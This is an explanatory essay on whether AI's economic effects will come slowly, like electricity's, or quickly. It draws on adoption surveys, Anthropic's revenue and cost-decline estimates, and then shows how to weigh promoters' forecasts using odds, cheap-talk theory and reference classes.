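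Promoters sometimes cite the slowness too. In *AI Is Our Electricity Moment*, the technology analyst Bajarin (2025) argues that sceptics who call the spending on AI a bubble have forgotten how slowly electricity paid off. He adds that electricity had speculative booms in the 1880s and late 1920s, and that the grid survived them.

Bajarin's history is accurate, but by this argument poor early results are a sign that AI is on schedule, and a technology that was never going to pay off would have them too. The grid's survival would also have done little for someone who bought utility shares at their peak, just as the internet's success did not help the shareholders of bankrupt fibre companies.

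### The case for slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns these into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations and laws adapt. Each step has its own limits, so faster invention does not necessarily speed up the rest.

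One limit is that AI may have to learn on the job. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, discusses an agent that books travel. The agent has to encounter real failures to learn how to handle them, but few customers want it to practise on their bookings. Narayanan thinks the consequences of mistakes explain why agents that write research reports became useful before agents that shop, since a reader can catch an error in a report before acting on it.

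Other limits come from stages of work that AI leaves unchanged. Suppose it takes three years to find a promising drug and seven to test it and get it approved. If AI cuts the search to three months, patients still wait more than seven years. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to their critics, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

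Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the case for a period of faster progress. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improving AI seriously, but still expect people and organisations to set the pace. They also argue that anyone who identifies clinical trials as the bottleneck should then ask whether regulators could reform them or whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. A forecast of "decades" is therefore partly a forecast about political choices, and the history of factory motors offers little evidence about those.

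Narayanan and Kapoor don't sell AI, but they have a stake in this position. They are turning it into a book and starting a research organisation based on it.

Software is a good test of their view because programmers took up AI so quickly. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI was writing more or less all the code at many companies and on many teams. He said they were releasing software moderately faster, but it was unclear whether users were better off, and the companies still needed engineers. He expects other office jobs to go the same way, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work in between. This is one observer's judgment, and he was already committed to the theory it supports. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier suggests that some firms gain considerably more.

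### The case for fast effects

The philosopher Dan Williams summarises the opposing view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). On this view, AI will automate most AI research within a few years, which will quickly produce systems better than any human at nearly every mental task, and those systems will change the world soon after they arrive. If that is right, electricity would be a poor guide, because people had to design every better dynamo and new factory layout themselves.

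A more modest case for speed doesn't need superintelligence. It only requires that the particular things that slowed electricity matter less for AI.

| What slowed electricity | Does it slow AI? |
| --- | --- |
| Most buildings had no wiring | Not much for users, who mostly have phones, computers and internet access already; suppliers do have to build data centres |
| Power was expensive at first | Less every year |
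| Toolmakers had designed machines for belts | Partly; most business software assumes a human user, but AI can rewrite some of it |
| Old factories still worked | Yes; existing firms have staff, contracts and routines that work well enough |
| Managers had to learn how to rearrange a factory | Yes; firms are still learning how to reorganise work around AI |

Narayanan and Kapoor concede the first row but think it makes only a small difference. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet, waited for computer prices to fall, and learned a little at work or at a friend's house before buying a computer. Today a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. They think this makes adoption feel dramatically faster when it is probably only slightly faster, because people mostly decide not to use the features.

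The fall in price is easier to measure. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% every quarter, which leaves it at about 8% of its original level after a year. Epoch AI found that this was 54 times faster than the fall in the price of electricity in the century up to 1973. If that comparison refers to compound rates, the price of electricity halved about every 15 years, while the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score halves about every three months.

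Their most striking example is also unusual. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 got 75% of PhD-level science questions right, at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Under 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The estimates also vary a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems to as much as 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

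One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors may be subsidising these prices. That is possible, but Anthropic's prices can't have been far below its total costs, because it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and its loss in the third was only about 3% of revenue.

A more serious problem is that the price of AI is often a small part of the cost of using it. Suppose AI drafts a contract for $2 and a lawyer charges $40 to check it. If the price of AI falls 13-fold, the draft costs 15 cents, but the total falls only from $42 to $40.15, or about 4%. Fuel was likewise a small part of factory owners' costs, and they gained more from rearranging the work than from cheaper power. For AI, the equivalent would be finding a way to use less of the lawyer's time.

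AI might also do some of the work of adoption. Stewart's upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. Some of them could connect old databases, rewrite software and answer employees' questions about new systems. Detroit Edison had to send engineers to install its customers' motors. OpenAI was still sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere in 2025, which suggests that AI could not yet handle adoption alone.

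Cotra raises a different problem with arguing from history. The slow case describes how long it takes for the last hospital or law firm to change, but she worries about where the first explosive effects will occur. AI companies could use their systems almost entirely to build better AI, so that little changes elsewhere until very capable systems arrive all at once. Surveys of ordinary firms would then show slow adoption until those systems arrived.

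Narayanan told Cotra that an agent able to reliably do the shopping or plan a wedding would be "super convincing", even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Evidence that staff at AI companies were deferring to AI across many kinds of decision, including management and purchasing, would also change his mind. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research and development is a step in that direction, but Narayanan points out that the highest level of automation on the company's chart was still at 0%.

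### How many people use AI, and how often?

The case for speed is that people can start using AI almost at once, while the case for slowness is that they will take much longer to use it for important work. The table uses a Pew Research Center survey reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), along with Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* and Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

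| What US adults reported | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using chatbots at all (Pew) | 33% in 2024 | 49% in 2026 |
| Using a language model in the past week (Rainie and Anderson) | 52% in early 2025 | 65% in May 2026 |
| Using AI to write at least weekly (YouGov) | 12% in August 2025 | 17% in 2026 |
| Using AI at least six days a week (Edelman) | 8% in March 2026 | 19% in August 2026 |

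The top two rows can't both be right if they measure the same thing, because weekly users of AI can't outnumber all users. The surveys may have reached different groups, or some respondents may have counted AI answers in a search engine as a language model. Either way, the 16-point gap is larger than the growth Rainie and Anderson found over more than a year, so comparing one survey's old figure with another's new one could exaggerate the growth or show a decline.

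Even on Pew's lower figure, about half of American adults were using chatbots less than four years after ChatGPT came out. Electric light took over forty years to reach half of American homes, and personal computers took about twenty. But chatbots run on phones and computers that people had spent decades buying, so their faster adoption partly reflects how quickly people will try something that costs them nothing extra.

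Frequent use is much less common. About one adult in five used AI nearly every day in August 2026, though that share had more than doubled in about five months. If the growth is real, its speed doesn't fit well with the idea that habits take decades to change. But this is only one poll series, and people who use AI every day may not use it for anything important. In the YouGov survey, 51% of adults never used AI to write, down from 60% about a year earlier.

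In a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, about 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). The most common use was looking for information, at 35%. About 21% said someone had used it as an assistant at work, and only 4.5% said someone had used it instead of hiring a person. Because the survey asked about households, the share of individuals who used AI was lower.

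The difference between trying AI and relying on it was even larger in earlier data. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The *Guide* cites a survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but that majority included doctors who had it transcribe dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

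The *Guide* also criticises a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far faster than Netflix, Spotify or Facebook. Netflix charged a subscription, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Facebook was of little use to people until their friends joined. Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganise their work. Threads, a social app from Meta, grew at least as fast and then became "something of a dud".

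One of the *Guide*'s examples can be used to argue against it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Because users no longer had to choose a model, this didn't require years of changing habits. Product design can't reform a hospital in the same way, but some barriers to adoption may be easier to remove than they look.

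### Anthropic's revenue

AI companies' revenue is a better measure of how firms use AI than surveys, because firms rarely keep paying large bills out of curiosity. Anthropic, which sells largely to businesses, had revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The half-year figure matches the quarterly results in its filing.

Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, while the price of a given level of performance was falling about 13-fold a year. If customers had kept buying the same level of performance, they would have bought about 150 times as much of it. But they moved to better models and harder tasks, so the 150-fold figure is mainly evidence that lower prices did not hold back Anthropic's sales.

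This is strong evidence against the idea that organisations always take decades to start paying for a new technology. It is weaker evidence about effects on the economy. Even at its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue is less than 0.1% of world output. If every dollar customers spent saved them five, they would have saved about 0.3% of world output. Steam likewise contributed little to British growth before 1830 because the industries that used it were small. Anthropic's revenue would soon stop being small if it kept growing at its 2025 rate, but growth had already slowed by the third quarter.

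Serving those customers is also expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than half of its revenue. Some of that spending went on developing new models, which customers may not pay for until later.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Baily and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve and Brookings, ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, which raised productivity once; the dynamo, which led to further inventions; or the microscope, which made research more productive. The answer affects how long any boost to growth would last.

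For example, a research tool that raises productivity growth from 1% to 1.2% a year would take about 15 years to match a one-time gain of 3% from better lighting, but its gains would keep growing after that. This assumes new ideas don't get harder to find at the same time.

Baily and colleagues judge whether AI is a dynamo by looking for the three traits of a general-purpose technology. Their evidence includes downloads of chatbot apps, web searches about AI, and trials such as one in which call-centre workers became 14% more productive. They also examine how AI helps researchers observe, analyse, communicate and organise their work, to judge whether it is a microscope. For this they also use patents, what companies tell investors on earnings calls, and the topics people ask AI about. Their case studies cover finance, health care, the information industry and electricity generation.

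Baily and colleagues found substantial evidence that AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. But much of this evidence shows interest or intention rather than results. A person can download an app and never open it again, and executives on an earnings call have a reason to sound up to date. Download counts also leave out people who use AI through other companies' software, so they could understate its spread. Baily and colleagues still thought it was too early to be confident that AI would raise productivity growth for the whole economy, and they expected firms to take a long time to integrate it.

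The case for the microscope has become stronger since they wrote in July 2025, because AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. But a proof needs no laboratory or patients, and a computer can check it. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones. Medical discoveries also have to pass trials before they benefit anyone.

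Narayanan has a further doubt about the microscope, because individual researchers have been getting more productive for years while science as a whole has, by most measures, been slowing down. He thinks AI could worsen the slowdown if researchers all consult the same few models and their ideas become more alike. That is a reason to judge AI's effect on science by later results, such as new treatments that work, rather than by the number of papers.

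### Farming and jumps in growth

Farming mostly comes up in a different argument, about how fast the economy can grow. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled in size roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry spread. Growth therefore sped up nearly 300-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. If AI caused another jump of a similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

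Hanson's argument is a good answer to the claim that growth of a few percent a year is a law of nature, because for most of history growth that fast would have seemed impossible. It is a poor basis for predicting the next jump, since it rests on only two earlier ones, and it doesn't show that AI would be the cause. The oldest figures also depend heavily on guesses about population, because nobody measured output in prehistory.

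We also can't learn much from the argument about how long adoption takes. Farming brought one of the largest accelerations in history, but it took more than 3,000 years to cross Europe, long enough for a farming economy to double three times.

Farming spread through the growth of farming families rather than through other people taking it up. If AI spread the same way, growth and adoption would be more closely linked. New companies built around AI might grow and take customers from older ones that never reorganise. The speed of the change would then depend more on how quickly new firms can expand than on how quickly old ones learn. Electricity spread partly this way, through new factories. It would help to know what share of each industry's sales goes to firms founded since 2022, but the surveys of AI use don't cover this.

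### Few cases, with dates chosen in hindsight

Steam, electricity and computers are only three cases, or four with farming, and they are not independent. Steam engines drove the first power stations, and computers need electricity. We can't estimate a reliable average from so few related cases, let alone how far a new technology might depart from it.

Historians also chose these cases because the technologies succeeded. In 1954, nuclear power looked to many people like the next electricity. Someone who applied electricity's timetable to it would have expected a few slow decades and then a surge in productivity around the 1990s, and would have treated every disappointing year as normal. Nuclear power never produced that surge. Forecasters today don't know for certain whether AI will turn out like electricity or like nuclear power, although AI's sales and spread already make the nuclear comparison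 look unlikely.

Applying the rough figure of forty years for electricity and computers to AI also requires a starting date, and AI has several plausible ones.

| Starting point for AI | Forty years later |
| --- | --- |
| 1956, the workshop that launched the field under its present name | 1996 |
| 2012, when neural networks won a major image-recognition contest | 2052 |
| 2017, when researchers introduced the design behind today's language models | 2057 |
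| 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3 for commercial use | 2061 |

The forty-year rule has already failed if AI's starting date is 1956. Historians can choose a sensible starting date for electricity because they know which early steps led directly to the electric factory. Nobody can yet make that choice for AI, and a later breakthrough could be a better starting point than any date in the table.

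## How can a promoter's forecast be combined with independent evidence?

Readers can combine a promoter's forecast with independent evidence by judging how much more likely each would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A statement should hardly change anyone's mind if the company would make it either way, but people should update a lot when a product passes a test it could easily have failed.

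### The odds rule

Suppose a company announces that within two years its AI will be able to run a firm's accounts without help. Before the announcement, a reader gave this a 20% chance. The calculation is easier with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A 20% chance equals odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Multiply the claim's earlier probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, then divide by the overall chance of seeing that evidence. The same formula, with "false" in place of "true", gives the probability that the claim is false. Dividing the first result by the second cancels the overall chance, which is hard to estimate, and leaves a simple rule:

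posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Say the company would announce that success is near with probability 0.9 if it is near, and with probability 0.6 if it isn't, because investors like to hear it. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%. (To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.)

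Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 companies in this position, 20 are near success, and 18 of those announce that they are. Of the other 80, 48 make the same announcement. So 18 of the 66 announcements, or 27%, are right.

An independent laboratory then tests the system on real accounts, and the system does well. The chance of this result is 0.8 if success is near and 0.2 if it isn't, so the ratio is 4. The odds rise from 0.375 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the laboratory reached its result without relying on the company's announcement.

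People with different prior beliefs can use the same likelihood ratio. Milgrom (1981) showed in *Good News and Bad News* that evidence with a higher likelihood ratio is better news whatever someone believed beforehand. The laboratory's result alone would take a sceptic from 5% to 17% and an enthusiast from 50% to 80%. Both would have reason to treat the result as good news, though they would still disagree.

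The 0.6 has the weakest support of any number in the example, because nobody has counted how often AI companies say success is near when it isn't. The table shows how much the result depends on this number.

| Chance of announcing success when it isn't near | Likelihood ratio | After the announcement | After the test as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 3 | 43% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% | 60% |
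| 0.85 | 1.06 | 21% | 51% |

The test alone would have raised the estimate from 20% to 50%. So a reader who can't decide how far to trust the company will usually learn more by looking for a test than by thinking harder about the company's motives.

### When a company admits doubt

The reader would have learned more if the company had instead admitted that success was uncertain. The company would do so with probability 0.1 if success were near and 0.4 if it weren't, so the admission would divide the odds that success is near by 4, from 0.25 to 0.0625 (a probability of about 6%). The announcement multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

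A company rarely has a reason to admit doubt about something that is going well, so an admission is good evidence of trouble. General Electric's early warning that nuclear power would be expensive therefore deserved extra weight, as does Anthropic's concession about its count of lines of code.

A statement deserves this extra weight only if it goes against the speaker's interests, and it isn't always obvious which statements do. For example, warnings about AI's dangers and modest sales forecasts can also help the company.

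### What a biased speaker can credibly say

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it at the time. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more but wants the listener to act slightly differently from how the listener would prefer to act. The speaker can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and there are fewer ranges when the two sides' interests are further apart.

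Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, set out the standard example. A speaker knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a listener has to guess it. The number could be the share of a firm's office work that a product can do. The listener wants the guess to match the number, but the speaker wants the guess to be 0.1 higher than the number. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual guess and the guess that side wants.

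A speaker who wants the listener's estimate to be 0.1 too high can't credibly give the exact number. If the listener believed it, a speaker who knew the truth was 0.5 would say 0.6. If the listener learned to subtract 0.1, the speaker would say 0.7, so a fixed discount fails when the speaker expects it.

The speaker can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". A listener who hears "below" guesses 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" guesses 0.65. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the speaker would like a guess of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65, and so doesn't mind which message the listener gets. The speaker prefers the guess of 0.15 if the truth is lower and 0.65 if it is higher, so lying doesn't help in either case.

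With two messages, the line between "low" and "high" is at 0.5 minus twice the bias. A bias of 0.05 allows a third message, with dividing lines at about 0.13 and 0.47. At a bias of 0.25, the two-message line reaches zero, so the speaker would say "high" whatever the truth and the listener would learn nothing.

Biased talk can still be useful. With a bias of 0.1, the two vague messages reduce the listener's average squared error by 63% compared with hearing nothing. The low message is more precise because it covers less than a third of the scale, which fits the earlier result that a listener learns more from an admission of doubt than from a boast.

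The example assumes that the listener knows exactly how biased the speaker is, that the speaker knows the truth, and that nobody ever punishes a lie. But an AI executive may know no better than anyone else what the economy will look like in ten years, and listeners disagree about the executive's bias. Blume and colleagues describe a variation by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the listener isn't sure whether the speaker is biased. Unbiased speakers can then reveal low values exactly, but not high ones. By the same logic, an honest AI company could get people to believe precise bad news but would struggle to convince them of equally precise good news.

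### What silence reveals

Companies can also choose which facts to publish. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most economic theories of communication into those where people can say anything, as in cheap talk, and those where they can hide facts but can't lie about them. Interviews about the distant future are closer to the first, and the accounts in a prospectus are closer to the second.

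Milgrom studied a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman might as well disclose everything.

For example, say four AI companies have each run the same trial, with scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. If none of them published, customers would guess that each had scored the average, 50. The companies with 60 and 80 therefore publish. Customers now guess 30 for the other two, so the company with 40 publishes as well. Customers then know that the last company scored 20, even if it doesn't publish.

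Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. Similarly, if a company announcing a new AI model shows results on five of the twenty benchmarks it is known to run, a reader should assume that the model did no better on the other fifteen than on the worst of the five, allowing for how hard each benchmark is.

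A company's silence is weaker evidence of bad results when the company might have nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose research is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one.

Suppose a reader gives a product a 50% chance of saving its customers money. If the product works, the company's trial has a 20% chance of being inconclusive. The company publishes every clear success and nothing else, so the chance that it publishes nothing is 20% if the product works and 100% if it doesn't. If no result is published, the odds rule lowers the reader's estimate from 50% to 17%. If the chance of having no clear result from a working product were 80%, the estimate would fall only to 44%.

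A company may also have a good reason to withhold even flattering evidence if disclosing it would help rivals, as Anthropic may have had when it redacted METR's evidence. This reason is less convincing for simple totals, such as how much of Claude's code Anthropic used without human corrections. Anthropic could presumably have counted that, so the omission is a reason for readers to lower their estimate a little.

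### Bets and spending

A company's heavy spending on AI is better evidence than talk, but it mainly shows what the company believes, even though people often treat it as proof that the company is right.

A bet works the same way on a smaller scale. Someone who stakes $300 to win $100 needs a better than 75% chance of winning to profit on average, so making the bet shows at least that much confidence. This holds only if the loss would matter to the bettor, and the $10 million bet that critics offered Elon Musk would have been a tiny part of his fortune.

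A company's capital spending may show less confidence in a forecast than it seems to. Say a data centre costs $10 billion and will bring in $30 billion if a forecast about AI comes true and $5 billion if it doesn't. The investment breaks even if the forecast has a 20% chance of coming true, because 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. The company could therefore sensibly build the data centre while thinking the forecast is probably wrong. Executives may also be spending other people's money, or may fear falling behind a rival.

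Sincere belief can be wrong too, as it was for many of the companies that laid fibre-optic cable during the telecom boom.

There is also reason to expect the biggest spenders to be too optimistic. Milgrom explains the "winner's curse" with an auction for oil rights. Suppose the oil is worth $100 million and five companies estimate its value at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. Their estimates are right on average, but the company with the highest estimate will probably win, and it has overestimated by $20 million. Similarly, the company that builds the most data centres probably has the highest forecast of demand. Heavy spending by several companies would be stronger evidence if each had made its own estimate, but they watch one another and often read the same forecasts.

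Welcoming an outside test may be a better signal than spending. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people disagree, each roughly expects an informative test to bring the other closer to their own view. For example, a promoter who is 90% sure of a claim and a sceptic who is 20% sure agree to the laboratory test from the first example, in which a good result has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A good result would raise the sceptic's confidence to 50%, and a bad one would lower it to 6%. The promoter thinks a good result is 74% likely, and so expects the sceptic's confidence to rise to 39% on average.

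A promoter who believes the claim should therefore want the test. Refusing it is a bad sign, unless the test is unfair or would expose trade secrets.

### Correcting a forecast with past errors

The odds rule needs a starting probability. A reader can get one from a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases with known outcomes. The reader can also use these cases to judge how far to correct a number in a forecast.

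The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that the work would take another 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then estimated from memory that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2013) recommend three steps. The forecaster first chooses a group of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to be comparable. The second step is to find the full range of outcomes in that group, including the failures. The forecaster then places the new project within that range, moving it away from the middle only for a good reason.

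A study of 210 transport projects in 14 countries compared the traffic that planners forecast when they decided to build with the actual traffic in the first year. Rail forecasts were 106% too high on average, or 65% if two unusual German projects are included. Road forecasts were also often wrong, but in both directions, and actual traffic was about 10% higher than forecast on average.

Rail projects usually compete harder for public money than road projects, so their promoters have more reason to exaggerate. Among the explanations managers and researchers gave for forecasting errors, deliberately slanted forecasts were the second most common for rail but not a main one for roads. This is some evidence that having a stake in a project distorts forecasts, though rail and road projects also differ in other ways and people don't always give the real reason for a mistake.

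Suppose that planners forecast 100,000 passengers a day for a new railway. If that is 106% too high, the corrected forecast is 100,000 ÷ 2.06, or about 49,000. Including the German projects would raise this to about 61,000. The range of past results is more useful than either figure. In 84% of the 25 projects, traffic was more than 20% below the forecast, and in 72% it was more than 40% below. This suggests roughly a 72% chance that the new railway will carry fewer than 60,000 passengers a day.

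The British government requires a similar correction. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells officials to raise their estimates of a project's cost and duration and lower its expected benefits, using errors in past forecasts where they have them. A promoter can reduce the adjustment by dealing with specific risks. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), officials add 66% to the £100 million estimated cost of an unusual engineering project, for a total of £166 million. If they then spend £10 million to remove a risk that would have cost £30 million, the project's cost rises to £110 million, but the adjustment falls from £66 million to £36 million, for a total of £146 million.

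This kind of correction seems to work for costs. *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that once British rail estimates included the adjustments and an allowance for risks, costs rose by an average of only 7% as projects moved through their stages.

There is much less evidence on benefits than on cost and duration. The closest category to AI in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* covers equipment, software and "leading edge" projects. Its starting adjustments add 200% to cost and 54% to duration, so a software project forecast to take two years would be expected to take about three. But the guidance gives no standard adjustment for benefits, because the consultants who studied past projects couldn't find enough data.

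### Is there a reference class for AI?

There are usable reference classes for some forecasts about AI, but not for the most important ones.

| Forecast | Possible reference class | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company will launch a product by a certain date | Its earlier promises about launches | Young companies have made few |
| A model will reach a certain benchmark score next year | Earlier scores on similar benchmarks | Progress can speed up or slow down |
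| AI will transform the economy within ten years | Steam, electricity and computers | Very few cases, and all of them succeeded |
| AI will match people at all mental work | None | It has never happened |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases may not predict an outcome more extreme than any of them. Rail planners in a new city can at least draw on many earlier rail projects elsewhere.

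For AI, it isn't even clear whether to move a promoter's forecast later or earlier. Even at Anthropic, AI probably took about 2.3 to 3 times as long as Amodei expected to write 90% of the code. Based on that case alone, a new forecast of 12 months would become 28 to 36 months. But OpenAI's forecast about scientific discoveries was too cautious, so the same correction would have made it less accurate.

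When several classes seem reasonable, reporting a range is better than picking one class. If one class suggests a 10% chance and another suggests 40%, a test with a ratio of 4 would raise these to 31% and 73%, but it wouldn't settle which class was right.

A reader who uses a reference class can also count the same announcement twice. In the first example, 27% of companies that announced success were right, so a reader who starts from 27% has already taken the announcement into account. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 again would wrongly raise the estimate to 36%.

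### One source heard many times

The same mistake is easier to make when analysts and journalists repeat a company's figure. Suppose a reader sees the announcement about accounting software on the company's website, in two newspapers, in an analyst's report and in a minister's speech. Treating these as five separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability from 20% to 65%. If the other four only repeated the company's claim, the probability should still be 27%.

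How much evidence each repetition adds depends on what the writer would have published if the company's claim were false. A journalist who copies a press release would have written the same article, so the article has a likelihood ratio of 1. An analyst who calls customers before repeating the figure adds a little evidence. If the analyst would repeat a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, the ratio is about 1.2, which raises a probability of 27% to 31%.

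This means tracing each figure to whoever first measured or estimated it, and using one ratio for each original source. For internet traffic in the telecom boom, that would have left only one claim, from WorldCom.

Independent sources can also share an origin. For example, Kwa's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is only as reliable as the company's own count of its code. METR's index of benchmark scores adds more evidence because it measures the models rather than the engineers' activity.

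Sceptics can be counted twice too. Ten articles that cite the same survey of firms are one survey.

### Don't insiders know more?

Company staff often know far more about AI than outsiders do, which is one objection to discounting what companies say. But that knowledge helps a listener only if it changes what the companies say.

A hypothetical insider knows for certain whether a breakthrough is near. The insider always says so when it is, and also says so 60% of the time when it isn't, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. An outsider with no stake is wrong 30% of the time in either case. When the outsider says that a breakthrough is near, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, so the outsider's claim is stronger evidence even though the outsider knows less.

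The insider's forecast could easily be stronger evidence, though. If the insider exaggerated only 20% of the time, the ratio would be 5. Demis Hassabis's remarks about a famous mathematical problem, for example, deserved more weight than many forecasters gave them. The ratio is probably higher when insiders forecast next year's models than when they forecast the economy.

### Does a discount punish honest speakers?

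Suppose half of all AI companies are fairly honest. They announce that success is near with probability 0.85 if it is and 0.25 if it isn't. The other half announce it with probability 0.95 either way. Across both groups, the average probability of an announcement is 0.9 if success is near and 0.6 if it isn't, as in the first example.

A listener who can't tell honest companies from exaggerators should raise the estimate from 20% to 27% after any announcement. An announcement from a company known to be honest would raise it to 46%, while one from a known exaggerator would leave it at 20%. The exaggerators make honest companies much less credible, but raising the estimate to 46% for every company would reward exaggeration.

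Honest companies can attach dates and probabilities to their forecasts, publish results that make them look bad, and list their old forecasts next to what happened. As a company builds up a record, listeners should rely more on that record and less on the industry average. Listeners should also avoid applying the same discount to every forecast. If they double every predicted timeline, a company that expects to take two years has a reason to say one.

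### The cost of being wrong

People sometimes judge a danger more likely because ignoring it would be terrible, or a benefit less likely because they don't want to look gullible. The consequences of a mistake should affect what they do, but not how likely they think the danger or benefit is.

Suppose a government and an investor are both considering the company's claim about accounting software. The government could spend £10 million now on retraining clerks, which would prevent £100 million of losses if the system arrives. The retraining is worth funding if the probability of that is above 10%. The investor could put £10 million into the company's shares, which would double in value if the claim is true and become worthless if it is false. The shares are worth buying only if the probability that the claim is true is above 50%, and the investor may want a higher probability than that to justify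 the risk.

| Evidence | Probability | Government | Investor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company admits doubt | 6% | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| The company announces success | 27% | Retrains clerks | Does nothing |
| The company announces success and the test goes well | 60% | Retrains clerks | Buys shares |

With an estimate of 27%, the government retrains the clerks and the investor doesn't buy the shares, even though they agree on the facts. If the government had raised its estimate to 60% to be on the safe side, it would still have retrained the clerks, but an investor who trusted the official figure would have bought the shares.

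The Treasury's guidance similarly separates a road's expected cost from the amount to set aside for it. Officials make a central estimate of what the road will cost. They can also work out a cost that only one in ten similar roads exceeded, which may be a sensible amount to set aside even though they expect the road to cost less.

It often helps to work out first how wrong a forecast would have to be to change the decision. The Treasury calls this point a switching value. In one of its examples, a project with an estimated initial investment of £2 million stops being worthwhile if the investment rises above about £2.58 million, or 29% more. Officials then need to judge only whether an overrun of more than 29% is likely, rather than predict the exact cost.

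The same approach can make some arguments about AI companies' honesty unnecessary. In the first table, the estimate after the test ranged from 51% to 75%, depending on how often the company exaggerates. The government should retrain the clerks at any estimate in that range. The investor has more reason to care how often the company exaggerates, because 51% is barely enough to break even.

The calculation can also show whether to wait for more evidence. After the announcement but before the test, the estimate is 27%. A good result would raise it to 60% and a bad one would lower it to about 9%. The result could change either the government's or the investor's decision, so both should consider waiting if the delay would do little harm. If retraining cost only £5 million, however, it would be worth doing at any probability above 5%, so the government could start without waiting for the test.
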